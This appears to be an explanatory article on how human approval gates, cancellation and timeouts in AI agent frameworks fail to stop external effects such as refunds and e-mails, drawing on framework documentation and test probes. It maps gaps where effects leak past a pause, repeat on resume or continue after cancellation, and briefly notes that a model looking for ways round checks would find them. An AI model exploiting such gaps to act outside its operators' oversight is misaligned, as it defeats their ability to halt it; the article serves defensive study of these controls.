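# Do approval, cancellation and timeout controls stop an AI agent's external effects?

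## How an agent's action reaches the world, and what a stop should mean

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model only produces text. That text can include a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with given arguments. The software then runs the function, which may send an e-mail, charge a card or change a database. Developers usually build agents on a framework, a library that calls the model, runs the tools, keeps the state of the run and returns the results to the model. Most frameworks also include stop controls, which let an operator make a run wait for a person's approval, reject a pending action, cancel the run or give it a deadline.

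A stop control acts on a process inside the operator's own system, but the operator usually cares about something elsewhere, such as a payment service's ledger or a customer's inbox. Whether halting the process also protects the ledger depends on the order of a few events. Much of the measurement of this comes from *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher. It tests six open-source frameworks and precisely defines what a stop would have to achieve.

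### From proposal to commit

For example, an online shop uses an AI support agent, and the agent's operator wants a person to approve refunds. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, and the refund then passes through six stages.

1. The model reads the message and proposes a call to the refund tool, with an order number and an amount. So far the refund is a line of text.
2. The framework parses the line, finds the matching function and schedules it.
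3. The framework dispatches the tool, which means that it starts the function, either in its main event loop or on a separate worker thread.
4. The tool builds a request and sends it to the payment service.
5. The payment service commits: it records the refund and moves the money.
6. The service replies, the tool returns, and the framework stores the result for the model's next turn.

An effect here is a change outside the agent's process that persists or that others can see. Khan treats an effect as happening at its commit point, the moment after which the tool can no longer withdraw it by itself, such as handing off an e-mail for delivery or sending the request that captures a payment. For the lamp, the commit point is the end of stage 4, slightly before the service's commit in stage 5. While the request is in transit, no money has moved, but nothing in the agent's process can call the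 request back. The shop can charge the customer again afterwards, but that is a second effect that compensates for the first.

A pause for approval belongs between stages 2 and 3. The framework suspends the run, saves its state and returns control to the caller until a decision arrives. The framework reads a rejection when the run resumes, so a rejection can prevent only what the pause has held back. If the refund has meanwhile gone out by another route, the rejection comes too late to stop it. The position of the pause matters more than the name of the feature. CrewAI, one of the six frameworks, asks for human input only after the tool has run, so Khan treats this as review after the fact and excludes it from the counts of failed approval gates.

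The later a cancellation arrives, the less it can prevent. Before dispatch, the framework can prevent the action by not starting the tool. After dispatch, the outcome depends on how the tool runs. An asynchronous Python function gives up control whenever it waits for something, and the runtime can stop it there. The runtime can't stop a blocking function on a worker thread this way, so the function may still send its request after the caller has been told that the run is over. After the commit point, cancellation changes only the agent's own records.

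A timeout is a cancellation triggered by a clock, and it has the same limits. *Graph Multi-Agent Pattern*, part of the documentation for the Strands Agents toolkit, describes timeouts as cooperative, meaning that a tool can run past the deadline if its code neither checks the cancel signal nor passes it to an interface that supports cancellation.

Typing "stop" into the conversation adds a message to the model's input, which may change what the model proposes on its next turn. The message enters the chain at stage 1, so it does nothing about a refund already at stage 3. A stop control should give the same result whether or not the model wants to stop. Khan reports that on one cancellation task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed both lookups and then, in 20 of 100 runs, replied without calling the consequential tool. The preprint describes this as useful behaviour but "a disposition, not an enforced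 guarantee". Even a model that is willing to stop cannot recall a request that a worker thread has sent. Willingness matters mainly where the controls have gaps, because a model that looks for a way round a check is more likely to find one.

### Four ways of running steps at once

The lamp's refund was a single chain. Agents often run several chains at once, because waiting for one lookup before starting the next wastes time. Pausing one chain does not automatically pause the others. Khan sorts the tested frameworks that have an approval gate into four execution models.

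LangChain's LangGraph runs a graph in rounds called supersteps. (The tests used release 1.2.7 for Python and release 1.4.7 of the JavaScript port.) Each node in the graph is a function. LangChain explains that a node stays inactive until it receives a message, then runs and sends messages onward, and that all nodes active in the same superstep run, at least conceptually, in parallel. The design follows Pregel, Google's system for computing on large graphs. LangChain's *Pregel*, a reference page for the JavaScript version, lists both parallel execution within supersteps and human-in-the-loop interrupts as features of the engine. If one node asks for approval and another issues the refund, both may be active in the same superstep.

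LlamaIndex Workflows (core release 0.14.23) uses an event bus. A step emits events, and each event starts the steps waiting for its type. A workflow can continue as soon as the first of several parallel tasks finishes, but LlamaIndex's *Concurrent execution of workflows* states, "The other tasks keep running. Nothing cancels them." This is harmless for five price lookups, but five tasks that each issue a refund would produce five refunds. According to the same page, a list of events that a step returns goes out only when the step finishes, so nothing goes out if the step fails first. An event that the step sends explicitly goes out immediately and is not withdrawn if the step later fails.

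Microsoft Agent Framework (core release 1.10.0) is an example of the third model, message fan-out, in which one component sends messages along several edges and all the receiving components start work. Microsoft's *Workflow Builder & Execution* describes each round in five steps: collect the pending messages, route them, run every target concurrently, wait for all of them to complete, and queue the new messages for the next round. Microsoft calls this wait a "synchronization barrier", which an operator could mistake for a barrier that holds back external actions. It keeps the next round from starting until the current one is finished, so it waits for a refund in the current round to complete and does not prevent it.

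In the OpenAI Agents SDK (release 0.17.7), the model's output determines which actions run in parallel. One model turn can contain several tool calls, such as a lookup, a refund and an e-mail, and the SDK runs them together. The set of parallel actions can therefore vary from turn to turn, whereas a developer who lays out a graph can see which branches are parallel.

Khan uses the variety of these four designs as evidence that the failure they share is not specific to one implementation. However, the designs are not fully independent. Microsoft calls its engine a "modified Pregel" model with supersteps, which makes it closely related to LangGraph. The preprint does not settle whether the failure recurs because the frameworks share a design pattern or because they all use asynchronous runtimes.

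### The barrier contract

What would it take for a stop to deserve the name? Khan answers with four clauses, together called the barrier contract:

- **B1, approval:** no gated effect of the run happens between the pause and the decision.
- **B2, rejection:** a rejected effect never happens.
- **B3, resume:** each logical effect happens at most once.
- **B4, cancellation and timeout:** after the caller observes the stop, no further effect of the run lands.

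In every clause, "happens" means "reaches the commit point", so any recorded run either satisfies or violates each clause. A tool that keeps computing after its timeout but sends nothing does not violate B4. The length of a pause does not matter for B1, so a refund that goes out after one second of waiting violates it just as one that goes out after an hour does.

B3 uses the term "logical effect" because two requests can be for the same refund. Some frameworks resume a paused run by restarting the interrupted step from the beginning. If that step issues the refund before it requests approval, the tool sends the refund again, although the shop intended only one. Software can recognise the repeat only if both attempts carry the same stable identifier, called an idempotency key, which could be built from the order number.

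The fourth clause, B4, is weaker than it looks because it applies only from when the caller observes the stop, which may be later than when the operator pressed the button. If the refund commits five seconds after the click and the framework confirms the cancellation at ten seconds, the money is gone but B4 has not been violated. A framework could even satisfy the clause by withholding its confirmation until every running tool had finished.

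The word "gated" is also ambiguous. Suppose the approval request and the refund are on parallel branches. On a narrow reading, B1 protects only the action waiting behind the gate, so it doesn't cover this refund. On a broad reading, B1 covers every consequential action of the run from the moment the run pauses. Khan's tests of parallel branches rely on the broad reading, as does the preprint's summary of the documentation, which it takes to imply that pausing halts the run's effects. But the preprint's argument from the operator's side supports the narrow reading. It says that someone who requires approval before a refund means that this refund waits, and is not thinking about event loops. That argument is hard to dispute, while the broad reading needs more support from what vendors have written, since developers often want unrelated branches to continue and Khan agrees that those branches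 should.

No vendor has published these clauses as a specification, as Khan acknowledges. Khan calls the contract implied and infers it from the names of the controls, documentation, practitioner guidance, and an issue that a framework maintainer filed, not from a survey of operators. Khan therefore argues that operators have been led to expect more than the controls deliver, and leaves maintainers to decide whether each gap is a bug or a choice. In the preprint's tests, none of the six frameworks met every clause that applied to it.

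The contract also deliberately omits any deadline for decisions and any requirement to reverse effects that have already occurred. All four clauses are prohibitions, so a system that held every refund forever would satisfy them.

### Complete mediation and the reference monitor

The barrier contract states a result, and older work on computer security describes what a checking mechanism needs before anyone can rely on such a result. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the work of a panel for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine. The panel assumed a malicious user who had legitimate access and could write programs. Its central idea was the reference monitor, under which the system checks every reference a program makes to any other program, data or device against a list of what that user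 or program may do. The hardware and software that implement this idea must be tamper-proof, be invoked on every reference, and be small enough to analyze and test completely.

Anderson describes a real system that fails these requirements. On the Honeywell 635 computer, a hardware register confined each user's program to its own memory. To read or write a file, the program called the operating system, GCOS III, which acted for it mostly in a mode that suspended the register's check, so the check was not always invoked. Even if GCOS III is counted as the checking mechanism, it was far too large to verify, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and several penetration exercises had already succeeded against it.

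Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) named the requirement to check every access "complete mediation". The principle covers recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of saving the result of an authority check to gain speed, and required any saved result to be updated whenever the authority changes. Both points apply to agents, because resuming a paused run is a form of recovery, and an approval that the framework stored before a crash and rereads afterwards is a saved check. The paper's glossary also defines a forerunner of the approval gate, the "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before access and that leaves room for human judgement. The paper also describes a small version of the cancellation problem, in which an owner revokes a user's access to a file in use. Letting the user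 finish may expose sensitive data, but cutting the user off at once may severely damage the work in progress.

For agents, complete mediation means that every path to an effect passes a check before the commit point. The reference monitor in the original principle can decide at once from a table, but an approval gate may wait minutes for a person while the rest of the program keeps running.

How much of the system an operator has to trust depends on where the check sits. With framework-local enforcement, the scheduler or process that runs the agent's steps also carries out the stop. The refund tool holds the payment credentials, so any code path that starts the tool before the gate resolves issues the refund. With structural enforcement, the effect cannot occur without passing the check. For example, the operating system may allow the tool's process to contact only the gate, or the gate alone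 may hold the key to the payment service.

The admission gate with wrappers lies between these. Every tool must get a release from a separate program before it sends anything. This moves the decision out of the framework, but coverage still depends on developers remembering to wrap each tool. Khan describes what happens when a developer forgets to wrap the refund tool. With wrappers alone, the tool pays out and nobody notices. If the operating system also enforces a network rule, the tool's connection fails with an error the first time it runs, so the mistake shows up as a broken feature.

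Anderson's panel saw little chance of securing a system by retrofit, partly because nobody could tell whether controls added piecemeal covered every place that needed one. A gate around an existing agent framework is a retrofit, and a network rule resolves the doubt about coverage only for effects that travel over the network. If the refund tool writes its instruction to a shared file and a nightly job pays the refund, the operator needs a separate rule for file access.

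## What documentation, protocols and law promise about stopping

No vendor has published the barrier contract, so a gap is a broken promise only if it contradicts what that vendor has written about its controls. The vendors' guides are specific about the action that waits for approval but vague about everything else the run is doing at the time. Several also warn developers not to assume that cancellation and timeouts do what their names suggest.

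### What a pause for approval covers

LangGraph's approval gate is a function called interrupt, which a developer places in a node's code. LangChain's *Interrupts*, a guide updated for release 1.2.12 or later, describes it as a way to "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input". When a node reaches the call, the runtime suspends the graph, saves its state and waits indefinitely. The person's answer becomes the return value of the call, and the developer's code determines what happens next. In the guide's example of a $500 transfer, a yes leads to a node named "proceed" and a no to a node named "cancel". A rejection therefore prevents an action such as a refund only if the developer has made that action depend on the answer.

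Khan relies on the phrase "graph execution" because it suggests that everything in the graph stops. But the guide covers only one parallel case, in which two nodes each ask a question and the caller must match each answer to its node. It doesn't cover a node that asks for approval while a parallel node issues a refund.

OpenAI explicitly promises that an individual tool call will not execute while it is waiting for approval. According to its *Guardrails and human review*, "The run records an approval interruption instead of executing the tool." OpenAI also writes that the run pauses until someone decides, but this does not specify what happens to other calls in the same model turn.

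A second guide, OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, in a copy from April 2026, calls the approval surface "run-wide". It then explains where requests appear, saying that a request from a nested agent shows up on the outer run. The guide also says an operator can decide only some of the pending requests and resume the run. The decided calls can then continue, while the undecided ones pause the run again. An approved e-mail may therefore go out while a refund from the same turn is still waiting. This fits the narrow reading of the barrier contract, in which each approval protects only its own action.

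A single approval can also cover many actions. By default, an approval in the OpenAI SDK applies to one call, but an option extends it to every later call of the same tool in that run. The SDK saves this decision with the run's state. If a shop worker uses the option when approving the lamp's $40 refund, a $400 refund later in the run needs no further approval. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted this kind of saved authority check. The rule that triggers an approval request can also be weak. In one of OpenAI's examples, an e-mail tool asks for approval only if the subject line contains the word "refund", so an e-mail headed "Your broken lamp" would need none. For shell commands in a hosted environment, the guide lists no approval option.

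Microsoft and LlamaIndex both describe their engines as letting parallel work continue until it finishes. These descriptions also favor the narrow reading, although they concern scheduling rather than approval.

### Running a node again after approval

LangChain's documented behavior conflicts with the barrier contract's third clause, that no effect happens twice on resume. When a person answers an interrupt, the runtime restarts the whole node from its beginning, so any code before the interrupt runs again. In its guide, LangChain tells developers to place effects after the interrupt, move them to a separate node, or make them idempotent, so that repeating them changes nothing. In the LangChain forum thread *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, Anthony asked whether a node can detect that it is resuming. A respondent answered that there is no supported way to do this and that the rerun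 is intentional.

These rules have consequences that are easy to miss, even in LangChain's own sample code. In one sample agent, the e-mail tool contains an interrupt, and a single node runs all of the model's tool calls in order. Suppose a developer replaces the sample's placeholder with a real mail service, and the model calls the e-mail tool twice in one turn.

1. The first e-mail reaches its interrupt, and the run pauses.
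2. The operator approves. The node restarts, the first e-mail goes out, and the second reaches its interrupt.
3. The operator approves again, and the node restarts from the top. LangGraph finds the stored answer to the first interrupt, so the first e-mail goes out a second time, followed by the second e-mail.

Going by the written rules rather than a test, an operator who approved two e-mails would have sent three, one of them a duplicate. An idempotency key for each e-mail would prevent the duplicate if the mail service honored the key.

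LangChain documents two further ways for an approval to go wrong. LangGraph pauses by raising an exception, so a general error handler around the interrupt catches the exception and prevents the pause. A refund issued after that handler would go out unapproved. LangGraph also matches stored answers to questions by position. If the questions in a node come in a different order when it reruns, the answer to one question can be applied to another.

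### Cancelled runs and expired deadlines

LangGraph added timeouts for individual nodes and a graceful shutdown in release 1.2.0, which came out on 12 May 2026 according to the blog post *LangGraph 1.2 Deep Dive*. A supervising program requests the shutdown, which the documentation calls a drain. According to LangChain's *Fault tolerance*, the run then stops after the current superstep and leaves a checkpoint from which it can resume. LangChain's reference for the JavaScript version adds that the request "does not cancel work that is already running". If the lamp's refund is in the current superstep, the drain waits for it to finish.

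LangChain's *TimeoutPolicy* entry describes cancellation at a run timeout as cooperative and warns that blocking code can delay it, although LangChain elsewhere calls the timeout "a hard wall-clock cap on a single attempt". LangGraph protects developers from one version of this problem by refusing to attach a timeout to a synchronous node. But the guide suggests running blocking code on a worker thread inside an asynchronous node. The timeout can end the node but not the thread, so the refund may still go out. LangGraph also treats a timeout as retryable by default, so a node with a retry policy could start a second refund while the first is still on its way.

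According to LangChain's JavaScript documentation, a node that ignores its abort signal "cannot be interrupted mid-operation", but the runtime still discards its writes. Operators could easily misread this, because the writes are updates to the graph's own state. Discarding them can remove the graph's record that a refund succeeded, but it doesn't reverse the refund.

LangChain's current guide warns much more directly that checkpoints do not protect payments, e-mails and external writes. A retry may repeat them, so the application must supply an idempotency key that the outside service recognizes, and the key must be in saved state before the effect happens. If a node generates a key, sends the payment and then crashes, LangGraph has saved nothing from that attempt. The retry generates a new key, and the payment service cannot recognize the repeat. If the acknowledgement goes missing, the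 developer should treat the outcome as unknown and check with the payment service before retrying or compensating.

This advice is recent. LangChain's page as of 4 June 2026 explained retries and timeouts but contained none of these warnings about external effects, so a team that designed its retries from it would not have been warned about duplicate payments.

In the OpenAI SDK, an operator can cancel a streamed run (one that delivers output as it is produced) either immediately or after the current turn. OpenAI's streaming guide also documents the delayed mode, which lets the turn finish, so a refund already in that turn goes ahead. Neither of OpenAI's approval guides explains what immediate cancellation does to a tool that has already started.

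### Native controls in frameworks and protocols

*AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) fills some of these gaps by comparing five frameworks and two protocols, using official documentation and released software. The comparison supports the case for the researchers' own containment system, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses, but most of its entries are narrow enough to check.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for an AI application to call tools on a server. Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard way for one agent to hand tasks to another, often on a machine that someone else runs. AutoGen and Semantic Kernel are earlier Microsoft frameworks.

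| System and release | How an operator stops work | What can hold an action before it runs | What happens to work under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A 1.0.x | Cancels one task at a time | Nothing for the operator; an agent may reject a task | The receiver attempts to cancel, without a guarantee |
| MCP, revision of 28 July 2026 | Cancels a request or a task | The application asks the user; consent is advisory | The receiver may ignore the cancellation |
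| LangGraph 1.2.16 | Cancels one run or several | An interrupt inside, before or after a node | The run's worker stops, but a tool call may have started |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.24.0 | Cancels a streamed run now or after the turn; sets a turn limit | Tool approval; guardrails on inputs and on function tools | Asynchronous tools stop at their next wait; synchronous tools continue |
| CrewAI 1.15.28 | Cannot cancel; sets time and iteration limits | A hook before each tool call | Guardrails and human review run after execution |
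| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Cancels a run, ends it after a turn or stops the runtime | Approval of code execution; a handler that can drop messages | Asynchronous tools and code executors stop; synchronous tools finish |
| Semantic Kernel 1.45.0 | Cancels a group of agents (experimental) or stops the runtime | A filter on function calls; a handler that can drop messages | Agents that already have their messages continue |

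The two protocols guarantee the least. Under MCP, as Zhan and colleagues quote it, the receiver of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". Under A2A, a server tries to cancel a task, but success "is not guaranteed". A cancellation sent over a network can arrive after the action has finished, so neither protocol could guarantee that every cancellation will stop the work. This is still a serious problem for operators, because a framework could forward every cancellation correctly and a refund could go out anyway, without anyone breaking the protocol.

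A2A also has no command to cancel all tasks at once. An operator whose agents have delegated thirty tasks to several servers has to list the tasks on each server and cancel them one by one. Under MCP, the application should confirm a tool call with its user before making it, but Zhan and colleagues classify this consent as advisory. An operator therefore needs to know how each application handles confirmation.

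The vendors' guides for LangGraph and the OpenAI SDK largely support the table. For LangGraph, Zhan and colleagues list breakpoints before and after a node among the ways to hold an action, but LangChain intends these breakpoints for debugging and recommends against using them for human approval. OpenAI gives more detail than the table on guardrails, which are automatic checks. Input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and tool guardrails run only on the function tools to which a developer has attached them. OpenAI advises developers who want to check every tool call to put validation next to the tool that creates the effect.

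The CrewAI row contains the most worrying detail. A developer can register a hook, a function that runs before each tool call and can block it. If the hook itself fails with an unexpected error, Zhan and colleagues report, CrewAI lets the call proceed, which engineers call failing open. For example, if the shop's hook looks up each order before allowing a refund and the order database goes down, the lookup raises a connection error and the refund goes out unchecked. OpenAI recommends that developers of cybersecurity agents do the opposite and "fail closed if review times out or becomes unavailable".

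This hook also complicates Khan's classification of CrewAI as having no approval gate before execution. Zhan and colleagues agree with Khan about the human review, but they count the hook as a control that can act before the tool runs. The two papers cover different releases (1.15.1 and 1.15.28) and address different questions. A hook that can block an action automatically can't necessarily pause a run, save it and wait for a person.

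The table does not include Microsoft Agent Framework or LlamaIndex Workflows. Khan describes Microsoft Agent Framework as the direct successor to AutoGen and Semantic Kernel, but it is a newer engine with a different scheduler, so the AutoGen and Semantic Kernel rows are weak evidence about it.

Across all seven systems, Zhan and colleagues find that controls which act before an effect run inside the agent's own process, not at the device or service where the effect happens. Work in progress mostly stops only if it responds to a request to stop, except where a process can be killed, such as an MCP server or AutoGen's code executor. In its cybersecurity advice, OpenAI tells developers to add independent limits on files, networks and identities to approvals and guardrails, which in effect means enforcing limits outside the SDK.

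### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

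The article applies to the system and does not list the external effects that must stop. "Safe state" could be read strictly. If a hiring agent stops computing while its rejection letters keep going out, it has halted, but a regulator could reasonably say that it is not in a safe state. A provider could also argue that letting a half-finished transaction complete is safer than cutting it off. The article does not say how quickly the system must halt or who must prove that the halt worked.

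The high-risk category includes systems for hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. A shop's refund agent would normally fall outside it. The duty also does not apply yet. According to a July 2026 report in *The National Law Review*, the EU's Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

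### Explicit promises and inferred ones

Khan audits five controls by comparing what the documentation implies with what the tests measured. Vendors' wording supports some of these implied promises much better than others.

Of the three controls, approval has the best support. OpenAI promises that a gated tool does not run before a decision, and LangChain's phrase "pause graph execution" could lead readers to assume that the rest of the graph waits too. Khan found no framework documentation telling operators that a parallel effect can proceed during a pause. Khan also cites an issue in which a maintainer treats a missing barrier across several interrupts as a defect, but this is only indirect evidence about a branch that contains no interrupt. The promise to hold the gated action is therefore explicit, but a promise to hold parallel actions can only be inferred from LangChain's broad wording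 and the apparent lack of any warning.

Khan's implied promise for rejection is that a rejected action does not happen. OpenAI's wording supports this for the pending call. In LangGraph, whether rejection prevents the action depends on the developer's code, as the transfer example shows.

The audit is least fair on resumption. Khan holds frameworks to an implied promise that completed work is not redone, and OpenAI does write that a resumed run "continues where it left off". But LangChain tells users in LangGraph's documentation that completed work is rerun. Khan acknowledges this disclosure and finds none for any other framework. A duplicate refund after a LangGraph approval still harms the shop, but a developer who read the guide had a warning.

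Khan takes cancellation to promise that work in progress stops, and a timeout to promise that nothing happens after the deadline. These promises come mainly from the controls' names. LangChain's phrase "hard wall-clock cap" encourages the stronger reading, but LangChain, Strands Agents and both protocols state explicit limits on stopping. These limits often appear in a class reference or a protocol specification, while the person who clicks "cancel" may see only the button. Khan's case is therefore better as a claim about what operators will believe than about what vendors have promised.

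Documentation, protocols and law can settle some disputes without a test. They establish that LangGraph reruns a node, and that an MCP server may ignore a cancellation without violating the protocol. They can't establish that a particular release behaves as documented, and they don't specify the timing of parallel work. LangChain's description of supersteps suggests that a refund step running in parallel with an approval gate will run. The scheduler determines whether the refund takes effect before or after the operator sees the approval request, and whether a rejection can still stop it. Finding out requires running the release and logging when each effect occurs.

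## Framework tests of approval and resume

Khan ran this kind of test on all six frameworks, at the releases listed in the first table below. The approval tests check whether other effects happen while a run waits for a person, and whether any effect happens twice when the run continues.

### How the probes work

Each test, which Khan calls a probe, builds the smallest workflow that could violate one clause of the barrier contract. No language model takes part. If a framework can't act without one, a script replaces the model and returns the same tool calls every time. The tool writes a line to a log at the point where it would have committed a real effect, such as a payment or an e-mail.

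Khan defined violations before running the probes. A violation of the approval clause is an effect in the log between the pause and the decision, and a violation on resumption is the same logical effect appearing twice. Each probe therefore has a yes-or-no result that doesn't require anyone to judge whether a framework behaved reasonably.

A log line is a simplified external effect, and Khan acknowledges that using one could understate protections inside a framework. The probes therefore also record what the calling program receives, including any exception.

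Because the inputs are fixed, even a single run is informative. If a framework issues a refund during a pause, an unusual model answer can't be the cause. Khan reports that every verdict was the same in at least three computing environments, and for LangGraph also on two releases. But the probes don't measure how often a working agent reaches the situation they construct, which depends on what models propose.

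### An effect beside the gate

The sibling leak is easiest to follow in LangGraph. Suppose the shop's developer builds a graph whose first node reads the customer's message and then starts two others at the same time. One asks a person whether to refund the broken lamp, and the other issues the refund.

1. The first node finishes, and LangGraph schedules both successors for the next superstep.
2. The approval node calls the interrupt function. This raises an exception, and the node stops.
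3. The exception does not stop the refund node, which runs in the same superstep and sends its request.
4. The superstep ends. LangGraph saves the state and returns control to the program that started the run, which can now show the question to a person.
5. The person says no, but the refund went out at step 3.

Khan lists the useless rejection as a separate result, called reject-after-effect, but describes it as a consequence of the leak and not a second fault. In every trace with a violation, the effect was complete before the calling program regained control. A faster reviewer could not have stopped the payment, because the approval request appeared after the money had been sent.

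The other designs also let parallel work continue during a pause. In LlamaIndex Workflows, a step pauses by emitting an event to request human input, while a parallel step continues. In Microsoft Agent Framework, one component pauses to request information while another that received a message in the same fan-out continues.

In the OpenAI Agents SDK, the two branches are tool calls in one model turn. Suppose the model proposes the refund, which needs approval, and an e-mail telling the customer that the money is on its way, which doesn't. The SDK holds the refund and records a request for approval, but it runs the e-mail tool before returning control with the request still pending. This is consistent with OpenAI's promise that a tool call does not execute while it awaits approval. But if the operator rejects the refund, the customer already has an e-mail promising it.

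| Framework and release | How a run pauses for a person | Effect on a parallel branch | Effect placed before the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | A node calls an interrupt | Happened during the pause | Happened twice |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | A node calls an interrupt | Happened during the pause | Happened twice |
| LlamaIndex core 0.14.23 | A step emits an event asking for input | Happened during the pause | Happened once |
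| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | A component requests information | Happened during the pause | Happened once |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | A tool call requires approval | Happened during the pause | Happened once |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | Only after the tool has run | Not comparable | Not tested |

Effects got past the gate in all five implementations that require approval before execution. These represent four designs, because LangGraph.js is a port of LangGraph. The sixth implementation, CrewAI, has no such gate, so the "five of six" in Khan's summary does not mean that CrewAI passed. The same CrewAI release did show problems with cancellation and timeouts.

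Khan also tested whether the length of the pause matters. In LangGraph, the probe waited 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds before deciding, with 20 runs at each setting. The parallel effect occurred during the pause in all 100 runs. In a similar test, LlamaIndex leaked in all 15 runs at every setting. This is expected from the trace above, because the refund goes out before the calling program learns there is a question. The time a person takes to answer therefore can't change the outcome.

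Another demonstration replaced the log entry with a real HTTP request to a server on the same machine. The request arrived 512 milliseconds before the rejection. Khan had scripted that delay into the test, so it doesn't measure how close the race was. The demonstration shows that the effect can leave the agent's process and reach another program before the rejection. It was a single run of a graph that Khan built from two documented features, parallel branches and interrupts, not one found in a product.

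One could dispute whether these effects happen "during" the pause. Khan treats the pause as starting once the approval node is involved, while the rest of the superstep is still running. LangGraph does not pass the question to the caller until that superstep ends. If the pause starts only then, the refund happened before it and did not violate the approval clause. A rejection comes too late to stop the shop's refund under either definition, but a specification based on the contract would have to say which event starts the pause.

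### A thousand random graphs

A hand-built probe's result might depend on an unusual choice of graph, so Khan generated 1,000 random workflows and ran them on LangGraph. Each workflow was a tree of three to eight nodes, so no node had more than one predecessor. Khan placed one approval gate at random and had one to three of the other nodes perform effects. The remaining nodes only read data. Before each run, a program classified every effect by its position relative to the gate.

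| Position of the effect | Happened during the pause |
|---|---|
| Parallel to the gate, in the same superstep | 577 of 577 |
| Parallel to the gate, in a later superstep | 0 of 331 |
| Downstream of the gate | 0 of 363 |

There were no exceptions in any category. An interrupt lets the current superstep finish and prevents the next one from starting, so the leak covers exactly one superstep. Effects that came before the gate on its own path or in earlier supersteps ran before the gate's node began, typically by about a millisecond. Khan does not count these as leaks because no pause existed yet. An approval node near the end of a graph therefore does not protect against anything the graph did earlier.

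The pause holds back only nodes in later supersteps, so a small edit can change whether it stops an action. Suppose the branch beside the gate looks up the order in one node and issues the refund in the next. The lookup runs in the same superstep as the gate, and the pause holds back the refund. If a developer later removes the lookup, the refund moves into the gate's superstep and goes out before anyone sees the approval question, even though neither the approval node nor the refund node has changed.

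The 331 effects in later supersteps were also delayed rather than prevented. In LangGraph, a rejection is just a value that the interrupt function returns to the node that called it. When the run resumes with a "no", the parallel branch also resumes, and its refund goes ahead unless the developer has made it depend on the answer. An operator could therefore block this refund by never answering but would release it by answering "no". This follows from LangChain's rules for resuming, not from the sweep, whose published counts cover only what happened during the pause.

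The sweep is good evidence about LangGraph's scheduler but covers a narrow range of graphs. Every graph was a tree with only one gate, so the sweep did not test joins, where two branches meet again, or loops, although many agents loop between a model and its tools. Khan did not extend the sweep to the other designs because Khan would have had to write a dispatcher to turn a random graph into an event workflow or a batch of tool calls, and the test would then partly have measured that dispatcher.

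The boundary may therefore be different in other frameworks. Microsoft's engine also works in supersteps, so it plausibly has a similar boundary. LlamaIndex Workflows has no supersteps, and according to its documentation parallel tasks keep running, so a whole chain of steps might continue alongside a paused one until the person answers. The small LlamaIndex probe can't show whether this happens, because a single parallel effect is enough to produce a violation.

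### Did the gate fail?

The best evidence in LangGraph's favor is that its gate held all 363 effects placed after it. The OpenAI SDK likewise held the call that required approval. Every effect that went out during the pause was on a neighboring branch.

This complicates Khan's argument that the leak violates what operators expect of approval, because nothing in the two-branch graph makes the refund depend on the question. They are only part of the same run. A developer who puts them on parallel branches specifies that neither needs to wait for the other, and LangGraph cannot detect that the question is about the refund.

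For tool calls, the equivalent objection is that nobody marked the leaked tool for approval. If the shop wants a person to check e-mails as well as refunds, its developer can mark both tools, and OpenAI promises in writing that the SDK would then hold both calls. A developer who leaves the e-mail tool unmarked has allowed it to run unsupervised. Stopping every unmarked tool whenever one call needs approval would also delay harmless lookups.

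The argument for calling it a failure is that the person who answers the question can be misled. This person usually did not build the graph and may see only a message that the run is waiting, so they could reasonably conclude that nothing consequential is happening. The refund e-mail shows that this can matter even when the developer's choice was sensible. Sending e-mail without supervision may be fine in general but harmful when the e-mail announces a decision that a person is still considering. A developer who marks tools one at a time has no natural place to specify that the e-mail depends on that decision.

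The probes show only that approval in all four designs covers a branch or a call, not the whole run. Khan's strongest phrase, that a gate "can be bypassed by a sibling branch", fits if the graph's author meant the gate to cover the refund, but much less well if the author deliberately left the sibling outside the gate.

Khan found the same leak in Temporal, a durable-execution engine that records the results of completed work so that a program can recover after a crash. Developers often recommend such engines for making agents more reliable. On server release 1.31.2, Khan ran an approval wait in parallel with an activity that had an external effect. The effect happened while the workflow's status was "awaiting decision", and a later rejection could not undo it. Khan doesn't accuse Temporal of breaking a promise, because its documentation never suggests that waiting in one branch pauses the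 others. Since the agent frameworks behave the same way and differ only in how they are described, much of the complaint against them concerns what vendors lead people to believe.

LangChain also offers ready-made human-in-the-loop middleware for approving agents' tool calls, which Khan's paper does not mention. According to LangChain, the middleware checks each proposed call against a policy and, if a person is needed, issues an interrupt that "halts execution". It can handle a batch in which only some calls need approval. According to its notes on the change that improved this feature, LangChain decided to raise one interrupt for all the requests in a batch.

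This design might avoid the leak within a batch of tool calls. According to LangChain's reference for the JavaScript version, the check happens after the model's turn and before the tools run. If the run pauses at that point, no tool in the batch has started, so an unmarked e-mail would wait together with the marked refund. But according to the same reference, automatically approved tools "execute immediately without interruption", which could mean that they run during the pause or only that nobody is asked about them. These readings give opposite answers to the question Khan tested, and a short test with one marked and one unmarked tool would settle it. Even if the unmarked tool does wait, the middleware would hold only the batch it inspects, so a refund on a separate branch of a larger graph could still go out.

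### Effects that happen twice

The second failure needs no parallel branch, because LangGraph restarts a node from its beginning when a person answers, as its documentation states. Khan's probe uses a single node that produces an effect before pausing, like one that refunds the lamp and then asks whether to close the customer's complaint. In both the Python and JavaScript versions, the log showed two effects after one approval. LangChain documents the restart for JavaScript too, so the matching results reflect a shared design rather than a coincidental bug, as Khan also notes.

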